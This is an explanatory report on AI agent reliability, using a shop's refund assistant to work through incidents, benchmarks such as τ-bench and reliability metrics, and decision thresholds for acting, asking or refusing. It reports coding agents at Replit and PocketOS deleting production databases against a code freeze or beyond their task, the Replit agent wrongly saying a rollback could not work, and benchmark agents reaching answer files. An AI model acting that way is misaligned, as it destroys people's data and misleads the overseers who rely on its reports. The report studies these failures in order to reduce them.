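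The chatbot's answer did not change Air Canada's fare rules, but the airline had to pay for negligent misrepresentation, which here means failing to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. Business Law Today also points out that the ruling is not a court decision. It is also unclear whether a language model was involved, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The case still shows that a system without write tools can cost its owner money when a customer acts on its answer, as Moffatt did by buying the tickets.

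### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, tried it in July 2025 and wrote about it on X. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin wrote that he had already imposed a freeze on changes.

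Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data from the production database while working in development, where programmers try out changes. He called this unacceptable. His only comment on the freeze was that Replit had heard the complaint "loud and clear". The account of what Lemkin told the agent, and how the agent came to ignore it, comes from Lemkin's posts. NDTV reported that Masad promised a postmortem to determine what had happened.

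The agent's explanation that it had panicked when its queries came back empty is weak evidence of what caused the command. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text in its context and in response to an angry question, and the explanation can sound convincing whether or not it is true.

The agent then made a second mistake by telling Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, could not restore the database. Lemkin found that the rollback did work, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. The Stack quotes documentation stating that a rollback includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up data that he could still recover.

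### PocketOS and the scope of a deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, hosted its data with a company called Railway. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When some login details did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume, which held the production database.

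PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor and Railway in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two companies had opposing interests, so the points on which they agree are fairly reliable. Both published the same command and reported that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, that it found an access token stored on PocketOS's side with far more power than its task needed, and that Railway's API carried out the deletion at once. Railway's dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours.

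Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging. This is no better as evidence of a cause than the Replit agent's claim that it panicked, but the command is consistent with it. The call identifies a volume but doesn't specify an environment, so nothing in it could have limited the deletion to staging. The agent had skipped a precondition, checking what the volume was used for, and the deletion affected more than the agent said it had assumed.

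Accounts of the recovery differ mainly because they date from different times. In his post of 25 April, Crane reported that the latest backup he could restore was three months old and that his customers were reconstructing bookings by hand. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports a partial backup and significant gaps at this stage. By 27 April, Crane had posted that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab then wrote that the customer was "back up with all their data". He explained that the backups had only looked unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies offsite.

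Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway considered the data restored. Techzine reports instead that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data, but its account matches Crane's first post and does not mention Railway's recovery, so it is probably out of date. PocketOS probably got its data back, although the claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the data was recovered "apparently in full", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

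The recovery also took longer than the 30 minutes cited by Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, because both count from when Cooper stepped in. By then, PocketOS had been without its data for more than a day, and rental companies could not find the bookings of customers standing at the counter. In PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, Crane accepts that PocketOS also made a mistake by keeping a production key on its computer.

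### Incidents without a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate from such cases requires knowing how many actions agents carried out in the same period without trouble. Nobody has published that number for Replit or Cursor. Three deletions would be alarming if agents had run ten thousand risky commands, but might compare well with human programmers' record if they had run a hundred million. The count of failures is also unreliable, because a founder whose database disappears is more likely to report it publicly than a customer who receives $200 by mistake.

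Most reports on PocketOS go back to Crane's post, so they do not independently confirm it, and some add details. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misinterpreted an instruction to "clean up unused resources", which does not appear in the post. The AI Incident Database entry is more careful, using the word "reportedly" and mentioning that Railway helped recover the data.

Other listings still contain early claims that turned out to be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists permanent data loss, although Lemkin had posted on 18 July that the rollback had worked. Damage totals based on such entries will be too high.

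The shop can use these cases to decide what to test, for example whether its delete tool can delete more than its description suggests. To find out how often its assistant pays refunds the shop does not owe, it would have to compare each refund in a random sample of completed refunds with the order and the policy in force that day.

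## Measuring how reliably an agent completes tasks

If the shop checks a random sample of last month's refunds and finds that 95% were correct, it can use this figure to budget for mistakes. The figure doesn't show whether the other 5% all came from one kind of request, whether the assistant would handle the same request correctly tomorrow, or how much harm the mistakes did.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average accuracy on a benchmark measures only capability. They say anyone who calls a system reliable has to define failure, state the conditions under which the claim holds, and supply evidence gathered under those conditions. The evidence is no longer valid once the owner changes the model, the documents or a tool. For the shop, failure could mean paying any refund it does not owe, and the conditions would include the kinds of customers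 who write in and the policies in force.

### Errors over several steps

Most refunds take more than one step. The assistant has to find the customer, the order and the policy, check dates, calculate the amount and call the tool. If the steps are independent and each is right with probability p, the chance that all n are right is pⁿ.

| Chance that one step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
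|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The formula also gives the step accuracy needed for a target task success rate. To get 95% of ten-step tasks right, an agent must get about 99.5% of its steps right.

The steps of a real task are rarely independent. The exact formula multiplies conditional probabilities:

P(all right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …

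Suppose 90% of the shop's requests are routine and the assistant never makes a mistake on them. On the other 10%, it gets each step right only half the time. Overall, it gets 95% of steps right, so the simple formula predicts that it will complete about 60% of ten-step tasks. It actually completes about 90%, because its errors are concentrated in the few requests that would fail anyway.

In other cases, assuming independence makes a system look more reliable than it is. The shop might have a second copy of the model approve every refund. If each copy missed 5% of the errors independently, only one error in 400 would get past both. But two copies that read the same withdrawn policy will probably both accept it. Pan and colleagues point to recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying their individual reliabilities.

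One error can also lead to another, as when a mistaken refund makes closing the account seem like the natural next step. The later error does not change the share of tasks completed without error, since the task had already failed, but it increases the damage.

Recovery works in the agent's favour. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they matter, the chance that a step ends up right rises from p to

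p + (1 − p) · r.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60% of ten-step tasks. If it also repairs 80% of its errors, its success rate per step rises to 99% and it completes 90% of the tasks. If it repairs only half its errors, it completes 78%.

The recovery rate r differs greatly between kinds of error. When a search returns nothing or the executor rejects a malformed call, the agent can detect the problem and try again. When it refunds $200 to the wrong customer, it receives a success message, so r is close to zero. It also cannot undo a permanent deletion, even if it notices the mistake. A high average recovery rate may therefore come almost entirely from lookups, with little or no recovery from mistaken refunds and deletions.

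### Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time

Running the same task several times reveals something that the average does not show. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If the agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ,

pass^k = the average of pₜᵏ over all tasks.

A tester can estimate a task's contribution to pass^k by running the task n times, counting the c successes, and dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from those successes by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With four successes in five runs, the estimate for k = 4 is 1/5.

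Suppose an erratic agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| All four attempts succeed (pass^4) | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| At least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Expected failures among 1,000 customers with one request each | 200 | 200 |

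The erratic agent scores far better on pass@k, which suits programming tasks where a test can pick out the one correct attempt. Pass@k is the wrong measure for refunds, because an agent that makes three wrong payments before the right one has not succeeded.

Pass^k matters directly when customers can repeat a request. If a customer asks for $200 she is not owed, success means refusing her. If she asks in four separate conversations, the erratic agent has a 59% chance of paying her at least once. The steady agent either refuses her every time or pays her the first time.

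The last row of the table shows that a high pass^k does not mean fewer mistakes. A shop that serves 1,000 different customers once each should expect 200 failures from either agent. The advantage of the steady agent is that its failures are repeatable, so the shop can look for them in advance and send those requests to an employee. This works only if the assistant or other software can recognise such a request when it arrives.

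Running the steady agent several times is also a poor way to catch its mistakes as they happen, because it makes the same mistake each time. The erratic agent's proposals would differ from run to run. If the runs were independent, and the shop collected five proposals before paying anything and followed the majority, 94% of its decisions would be right.

### The τ-bench family

In τ-bench, the agent serves a customer played by another language model. Each task gives the customer an identity and a goal, such as moving a flight to an earlier departure. The agent receives a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database. At the end, software compares the database with the correct final state. The original version covers an airline and an online shop.

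A check of the final state misses some dangerous shortcuts. An agent that changes the right booking without verifying the customer's identity still passes.

A later version, τ²-bench, adds a telecommunications company whose customers also have tools and have to work with the agent to solve a technical problem. In *τ-Knowledge*, the bank simulation by Shi and colleagues, the agent also has to find the relevant rules in a large document collection.

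Scores on the older domains are now high. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a 2026 collection of results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* ranked GPT-5.1 first, at 80.0%, on 20 November 2026. OpenRouter forwards requests to companies that host models, and uses the benchmark to compare hosts rather than models. A shop that changes hosts but keeps its model may therefore have reason to repeat its tests.

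Sierra, the company that makes τ-bench, reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The best result it reports on *τ-Knowledge* is 37.4%, by GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. That is 11.9 percentage points above the best result when the benchmark launched, and close to the 40% that models reached at the time if given the right documents. The shop's assistant has to find the relevant policies itself, so its work is more like the *τ-Knowledge* tasks than the airline, retail and telecom ones.

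The best pass^4 on *τ-Knowledge* at launch was 9.3%, with an average success rate of about 25%. An agent with the same 25% chance on every task would have a pass^4 of only 0.4%, while one that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and never on the rest would have 25%. The actual result falls between these because the agent completed some tasks reliably, while many of its other successes were on tasks it could also fail.

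Of the 50 original airline test tasks, 24 were flawed. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a description of the 26 that remain, some answer keys contained wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights when the policy did not allow it. Other tasks were ambiguous or asked for actions on dates that had already passed. An agent that followed the policy could fail a flawed task, and repeating the task would make the agent look consistently wrong.

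Test material can also leak. In December 2025, Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* withdrew all results of one agent because the agent's worked examples included test tasks. If an agent has seen the answers in advance, its score is weak evidence of how it would treat a new customer.

### A simulated company

TheAgentCompany tests a wider range of office work. Milsom (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, describes it as a simulated software company with a code repository, shared documents, a chat system and a project tool for staff tickets. Its 175 tasks come from software development, project management, human resources, finance and administration. Agents may have to update a ticket, fill in a form or ask a colleague, played by a language model, for missing information.

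Each task has several checkpoints, which earn partial credit. The best of seven models, Claude 3.5, completed 24% of the tasks and scored about 34% with partial credit. The model is old, and current ones may do far better. Partial credit helps developers see where an agent gets stuck, but it can overstate the reliability of an agent that takes write actions. For example, an assistant that finds the right customer and policy but pays the wrong amount has passed two of three checkpoints.

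Milsom built 12 finance tasks in the same environment, each in two versions. One left more of the method to the agent, and the other specified details such as file locations and formats. The more specific instructions generally improved results. The agents had more trouble finding the right files and delivering the result in the right place than doing the arithmetic. A shop may therefore gain more from telling its assistant exactly which record to check than from using a model that is better at arithmetic.

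### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure what an average success rate leaves out. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems whose failures can kill, and found four recurring concerns. They turned each concern into measures that range from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

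Consistency is the degree to which an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. The main measure, outcome consistency, uses the share of successful runs on each task, p̂:

outcome consistency = the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks.

On the first measure, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs. The second measure compares how often the agent uses each kind of action across runs, and the third compares the order of its actions. The fourth compares the resources it uses, such as cost and time.

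Robustness is the degree to which success survives changes that should not matter:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the effects of tool failures, changes to formats and field names in the tools' data, and reworded requests. A member who writes "end my plan" should get the same treatment as one who writes "cancel my subscription".

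Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100. They scored the answers with

predictability = 1 − the average of (c − y)²,

where c is the confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is one minus the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. They also reported separately how well the average confidence matched the success rate and how well confidence separated successes from failures. The agent gives its number only after it has finished, so a shop could use it to select refunds for review but not to stop them. Judging a single call before it runs is a different problem.

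Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violation is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations).

The rules for customer service include verifying identity, charging and refunding the right amounts, and changing nothing without authorisation. A language model, GPT-4o, checks the record of each run for violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

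The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a good average could hide a rare catastrophe.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They used a temperature of zero where they could, to limit random variation in the models' output. Any differences between runs then came mainly from sources such as rounding in parallel computation.

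Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over these two years. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists average accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% across the two benchmarks, but reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Princeton University's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show where the gains came from:

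| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Tasks without a rule violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.80 to 0.83. The share of tasks without a violation did not improve.

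GPT-5.5 is a real agent that succeeds about 80% of the time, and its published results allow a rough comparison with the erratic and steady agents. The results fit 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of 26 tasks, although the paper describes five runs per task. If that reading is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19 tasks, about 70%, and had mixed results on five. An erratic agent with the same average would succeed all three times on only 50% of tasks. GPT-5.5 is therefore closer to the steady agent, and a shop that tested such a model on its own requests could probably predict many of its failures.

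Across the study, agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run but varied their order. This is a concern for the shop when one action must come before another, such as checking for open orders before a deletion. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some were less accurate on reworded requests. The losses were larger on GAIA's open research tasks than in customer service, where a slightly misread request usually still leads to one of a few possible actions. On a research task, a similar misreading can send the agent on an entirely different search.

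The newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did, but it was less useful for telling which tasks had failed. The most accurate agent in the tracker, with 80.0% accuracy, gave a success higher confidence than a failure in only 54% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The newest models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation in all models was a wrong charge or refund. GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.96 corresponds to a violation of some kind in about 6% of the tasks, which a shop could easily miss if it looked only at the score.

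The tracker added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 after the first version of the study. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability did not improve nearly as fast. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton University had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the study has no results for models released after May 2026.

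### Objections to the metrics

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. For example, one agent may fail erratically and another steadily. They accept that a model that never failed would not need these measures, since it would also be consistent, but current models are far from perfect.

The comparison between the growth of accuracy and the growth of the overall reliability score is harder to defend, because the two have different scales and part of the reliability score had little room to rise. Robustness was already 0.98 for Claude 3 Haiku, even though that model failed four in five airline tasks under normal conditions. Robustness is a ratio, so the model scored high because it did about as badly when conditions changed.

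Outcome consistency has a similar problem because it does not rise steadily with accuracy. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, although the model has become more capable. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while another with 66.5% accuracy has 0.69.

The predictability score errs in the opposite direction. An agent that always states a confidence of 90% scores 0.35 if it succeeds on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80%, although in both cases its confidence carries no information about any particular task. These scores are close to those of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, respectively. GPT-5.5's confidence also separated successes from failures better, in 72% of comparisons against 41% for Claude 3 Haiku. But much of the gap between their predictability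 scores follows from accuracy alone, and that gap accounts for most of the difference in their overall reliability.

The separate measures therefore support the finding better than the overall score does. Consistency improved little, sensitivity to wording still varies widely between models, and confidence remains a weak guide to individual failures. The size of the gap between the two overall curves depends heavily on how the researchers built the score. They call their choice of measures subjective and advise users to look at the ones that matter for their application.

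An early version of the consistency formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, and the researchers replaced it after outside readers noticed the mistake. The new formula describes only the observed runs. It tends to overestimate consistency when there are few runs, because an agent can easily succeed three times in a row by luck. The erratic agent has a true outcome consistency of 0.36, but it would score 0.49 on average after five runs and 0.57 after three. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task also changes accuracy by almost four percentage points.

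The fault test is milder than its 20% rate of injected faults suggests. The published procedure retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about one fault in ten persists and the agent sees a failure in roughly 2% of calls. Calls that end in a fault have never run, so the test leaves out the case in which a refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that pays twice after every timeout could still score well.

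The safety score depends on GPT-4o's judgement, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation. The weights are also debatable, because the most serious violation, such as deleting a customer's account, counts only four times as much as a minor one. The conversion of GPT-4o's ratings is lenient too, because violations that its instructions call medium severity count as low in the score, and those they call high count as medium.

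In the earlier GAIA set-up, agents could reach a file containing the correct answers, and some went straight to websites that host the whole test. The researchers closed these loopholes for the final version.

Not every user wants high scores on every measure. Someone who uses a model to collect ideas may prefer different results each time, and an agent that varies its steps may handle obstacles better. Rabanser and colleagues recommend leaving out measures that conflict with the agent's purpose. An agent that handles refunds should reach the same outcome whenever the facts are the same, but the order of two lookups usually doesn't matter.

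The researchers also argue that their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind several public failures, including the database deletion at Replit. They matched measures to incidents in hindsight and did not test Replit's agent. An agent that follows a rule against deleting data in 99 of 100 rewordings would score 0.99 for robustness, but it could still delete a company's database in the remaining one.

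Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its output first. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to an employee who reviews its work, but they consider it unacceptable if it acts on its own. The same test results could therefore justify letting the shop's assistant draft refunds for staff to review, but not letting it issue them automatically.

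## Setting the threshold for automatic action

An assistant that is right nine times out of ten may be reliable enough to open tickets by itself but far too unreliable to delete accounts. How reliable it must be for a given action depends on how much the shop gains when the action is right and loses when it is wrong.

### Where acting and not acting are worth the same

Decision theory weighs probabilities against stakes, and Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it to software assistants in 1999. His test system, LookOut, read each email that a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and draft an appointment, or leave the user alone. This gives four possible outcomes, each with a utility, a number for how good the outcome is:

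| | The user has the goal (G) | The user does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts (A) | u(A,G) | u(A,¬G) |
| The system does not act (¬A) | u(¬A,G) | u(¬A,¬G) |

In the shop's case, G stands for "the proposed action is right", meaning that the customer, the amount and the policy are all correct. If p is the probability of G, the expected utilities are

acting: p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

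not acting: p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G).

Both are straight lines when plotted against p. Not acting is better at p = 0 and acting is better at p = 1, so the lines cross once. Horvitz calls the crossing point p*, and the system should act when p is above it.

The formula becomes simpler if everything is measured against not acting. Let B be the benefit of a right action, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and let C be the loss from a wrong one, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Acting is then worth pB − (1 − p)C on average and not acting is worth zero. The two are equal at

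p* = C / (B + C).

In terms of odds, the same rule is to act if p/(1 − p) is greater than C/B. If a wrong action costs 20 times what a right one gains, the shop needs more than 20 right actions for every wrong one.

This rule has a forerunner in pattern recognition called the reject option. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by C. Chow. In the simplest form of the reject option, a system gives its most probable answer only if that answer's probability is above a threshold, and otherwise declines to answer.

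A threshold can also be very low. In one case from *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same formula, a college decides whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the probability of a dropout is above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

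### Thresholds for a ticket, a refund and a deletion

The dollar amounts below are illustrative. "Not acting" means the assistant does nothing and the customer has to phone the shop. A correct ticket saves $5 in staff time, and a correct refund or deletion saves $6. A wrong ticket wastes $10 of staff time. The $200 for a wrong refund assumes the shop never gets the money back, and the $20,000 for a wrong deletion covers a lost customer, the work of reconstructing records and possible legal claims.

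| Action | Benefit B | Loss C | Threshold | Right actions needed per wrong one | Average result per action at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | $5 | $10 | 0.67 | 2 | $4.25 gain |
| Refund $200 | $6 | $200 | 0.971 | 33 | $4.30 loss |
| Delete an account | $6 | $20,000 | 0.9997 | 3,333 | $994.30 loss |

A shop whose refund decisions are 95% correct therefore loses money by paying refunds automatically, but it would benefit from opening tickets automatically at the same accuracy.

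No single threshold suits all three actions. If the shop required 0.9997 for everything, staff would open almost every ticket by hand. With a threshold of 0.67, the shop would automatically issue a refund that had a 70% chance of being right, at an average loss of $55.80.

Horvitz points out that anyone who sets a threshold by hand is implicitly assuming utilities. A 95% threshold makes sense only if a wrong action costs 19 times what a right one gains, or $114 when the gain is $6. A manager who picks 95% for both refunds and deletions is therefore assuming, probably unintentionally, that a wrongly deleted account costs $114.

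When C is much larger than B, the error rate the shop can accept is roughly B/C, so if the estimate of C is off by a factor of two, the acceptable rate is off by nearly the same factor. If a wrong refund really costs $400, the shop can accept 1.5% errors instead of 2.9%. If it costs $100 because the shop recovers half the money, the shop can accept 5.7%.

Stakes also vary with the situation. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted calendar window disturbs a user more when they are focused on another task, which raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

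A system that is uncertain about the full action can usually take a smaller one. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly in such cases. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, for example, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an assistant that is only 90% sure that a refund is due can open a ticket for staff to review.

### When a $2 review is worth paying for

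Suppose an employee can check a proposed refund before it runs, and each review costs R = $2 of her working time. If she approves every correct refund and stops every wrong one, a review is worth pB − R on average.

This is better than not acting if pB is greater than R, so p must be above R/B = 2/6 = 0.33. Compared with automatic payment, the review avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)C and costs R. It is worth the price as long as (1 − p)C is greater than R, which means that p must be below

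1 − R/C = 1 − 2/200 = 0.99.

Review is therefore the best option for refunds between 0.33 and 0.99. Without a reviewer, the shop would pay automatically at 0.971 or above, so having a reliable reviewer raises the threshold for automatic payment.

Now suppose that the employee never blocks a right refund but misses a share m of the wrong ones. The value of a review falls to

pB − (1 − p)mC − R.

Setting this equal to zero gives the lower limit, and setting it equal to the value of automatic payment gives the upper limit:

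lower limit = (R + mC) / (B + mC)

upper limit = 1 − R / ((1 − m)C).

If she misses 30% of errors, mC is $60, the lower limit is 62/66 (about 0.94), and the upper limit is 1 − 2/140 (about 0.986).

| Action | Review is best with a perfect reviewer | Review is best if the reviewer misses 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Open a ticket | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.71 |
| Refund $200 | 0.33 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.986 |
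| Delete an account | 0.33 to 0.9999 | 0.9993 to 0.99986 |

Most of the change is at the lower end. The shop can make money on a batch of refunds that is half wrong if the reviewer catches every error, but not if she misses 30% of them, because each missed error costs as much as 33 correct refunds earn. Even at p = 0.90, sending refunds to her loses $2.60 a case, so the shop does better by not proposing them at all. The formula doesn't give the share of errors that real employees miss, which has to be measured.

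The band disappears if review is too expensive or too unreliable. Review has its greatest advantage over the other two options at p*, where it is worth (1 − m)BC/(B + C) before subtracting the cost of the review. In the refund example, that is $5.83 with a perfect reviewer and $4.08 with one who misses 30% of errors. If review costs $2 a case, a reviewer who misses more than about two thirds of the errors is never worth using.

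### Execute, ask or refuse

Horvitz also included a third option, asking the user. Asking does less harm than acting if the user doesn't want the service, but is more trouble than acting if the user does. There are therefore two thresholds. The system does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts automatically above the upper one.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, extends this to robots that receive instructions in ordinary language, and distinguishes between kinds of error. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible to carry out or unsafe. The robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse it, and each combination has a loss:

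| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum probability of "clear" for executing, if this is the only alternative | – | 5/6 | 2/3 | 18/19 |

The system chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing it and p + 2(1 − p) for asking. These are equal at p = 18/19, or about 0.947. The other thresholds are calculated the same way.

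If an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, the system should therefore carry it out when the remaining 10% is the chance that it is ambiguous, but ask first when the remaining 10% is the chance that it is dangerous. A rule with a single threshold for "probably right" treats both cases the same. When the shop issues a refund, for example, the remaining doubt may be about the reason code on the form or about which of two Daniel Webers should get the money.

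Raising the loss for an unsafe execution makes the robot ask more often but not refuse more often, because the choice between asking and refusing doesn't depend on that loss.

Derner fitted CATWAY on 432 household instructions and then tested it without changes on other instructions, using three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On 441 new household instructions, the average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when a model chose an action itself. In two other robot settings, it was 0.05 compared with 0.31. CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models, though the true rate of unsafe execution could still be up to about 2% for each model.

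CATWAY calls the language model eleven times for each decision, and it carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions, while the model alone carried out 92%. In the unfamiliar settings, it showed no statistically significant improvement over a single threshold on the most probable condition, a rule similar to Chow's. Derner also defined both the family of 120 variants from which he selected CATWAY and the selection rule after seeing test results. The case for separating kinds of error therefore rests more on the derivation than on the size of the measured gains.

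### Questions with unreliable answers

A customer's answer can also be wrong or unhelpful. The member who wants to cancel knows whether she wants to lose her account, but she can't tell the assistant which policy is in force. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, include unreliable answers in the calculation. Their simulated robot has failed at a task, such as lifting an object, and must act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong.

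A right repair costs 1 unit and a wrong one costs 11, including the repair that follows it. A question costs 3. The person gives the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

acting: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.80 · 1 + 0.15 · (11 − 10p) + 0.05 · 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

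The third term in the second line covers the case where the answer is unhelpful and the robot has to rely on its own diagnosis. Asking has the lower expected loss when p is below 0.588. This threshold would be 0.70 if the person were always right, so unreliable answers are a reason to ask less. If each question adds a loss of 1, the robot should ask when p is below 0.82, and if each adds 10, it should never ask.

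Even so, asking one question made the models in the study much more accurate. Without asking, the four models with usable data were no better at naming the cause than always guessing the most common one. When they asked, they were right 70 to 81% of the time, which made them about as reliable as the simulated person who answered. But that person used the exact wording of the options in the models' list. When the same information came in everyday language, such as a remark that the object had slipped through the robot's fingers, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. A question may therefore help a shop's model more if the customer picks from two clearly labelled choices than if she explains in her own words.

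Pathak and Krishna also let the robot read its own force sensors, at a penalty of 0.5 units. Once the penalty for asking a question reached 6 units, reading the sensors became the best option for four of the six models. The shop's equivalent is a lookup in the order database, which usually carries a smaller penalty than a question and doesn't interrupt anyone.

### When the stakes are too high for the check

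Wang and colleagues show that checking more as the stakes rise is sometimes wrong, although it seems sensible. They study agents that rely on stored information, such as a shipping address saved sixty days ago. An agent may reasonably use that address unchecked to send printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases.

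With an imperfect check and suitable costs, the right way for an agent to treat the same piece of information provably changes as the stakes rise. When the stakes are low, the agent should act without checking. At higher stakes it should check first, and at the highest it should decline without checking, because even a positive result would leave too much risk.

The refund figures give the same pattern. With p = 0.90, a benefit of $6, and the $2 reviewer who misses 30% of errors, the shop should act automatically if a mistake costs less than about $29, send the case for review if it costs between $29 and $113, and decline if it costs more. With a perfect reviewer, review is best for any loss above $20, with no upper limit.

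Their system, AMV-Guard, also adds limits to the expected-cost rule. It lets an action run only if

R ≤ δ, R ≤ κ and H ≤ ε.

Here R is the expected loss from acting, not the price of a review, and κ is the cost of declining. H is the probability that the loss will exceed δ, and ε is the highest such probability the operator accepts. Suppose the shop sets δ at $50, κ at $6 and ε at 1%. A refund with p = 0.98 is above the ordinary threshold of 0.971. It has an expected loss of $4 and passes the first two tests, but it fails the third because it has a 2% chance of losing $200.

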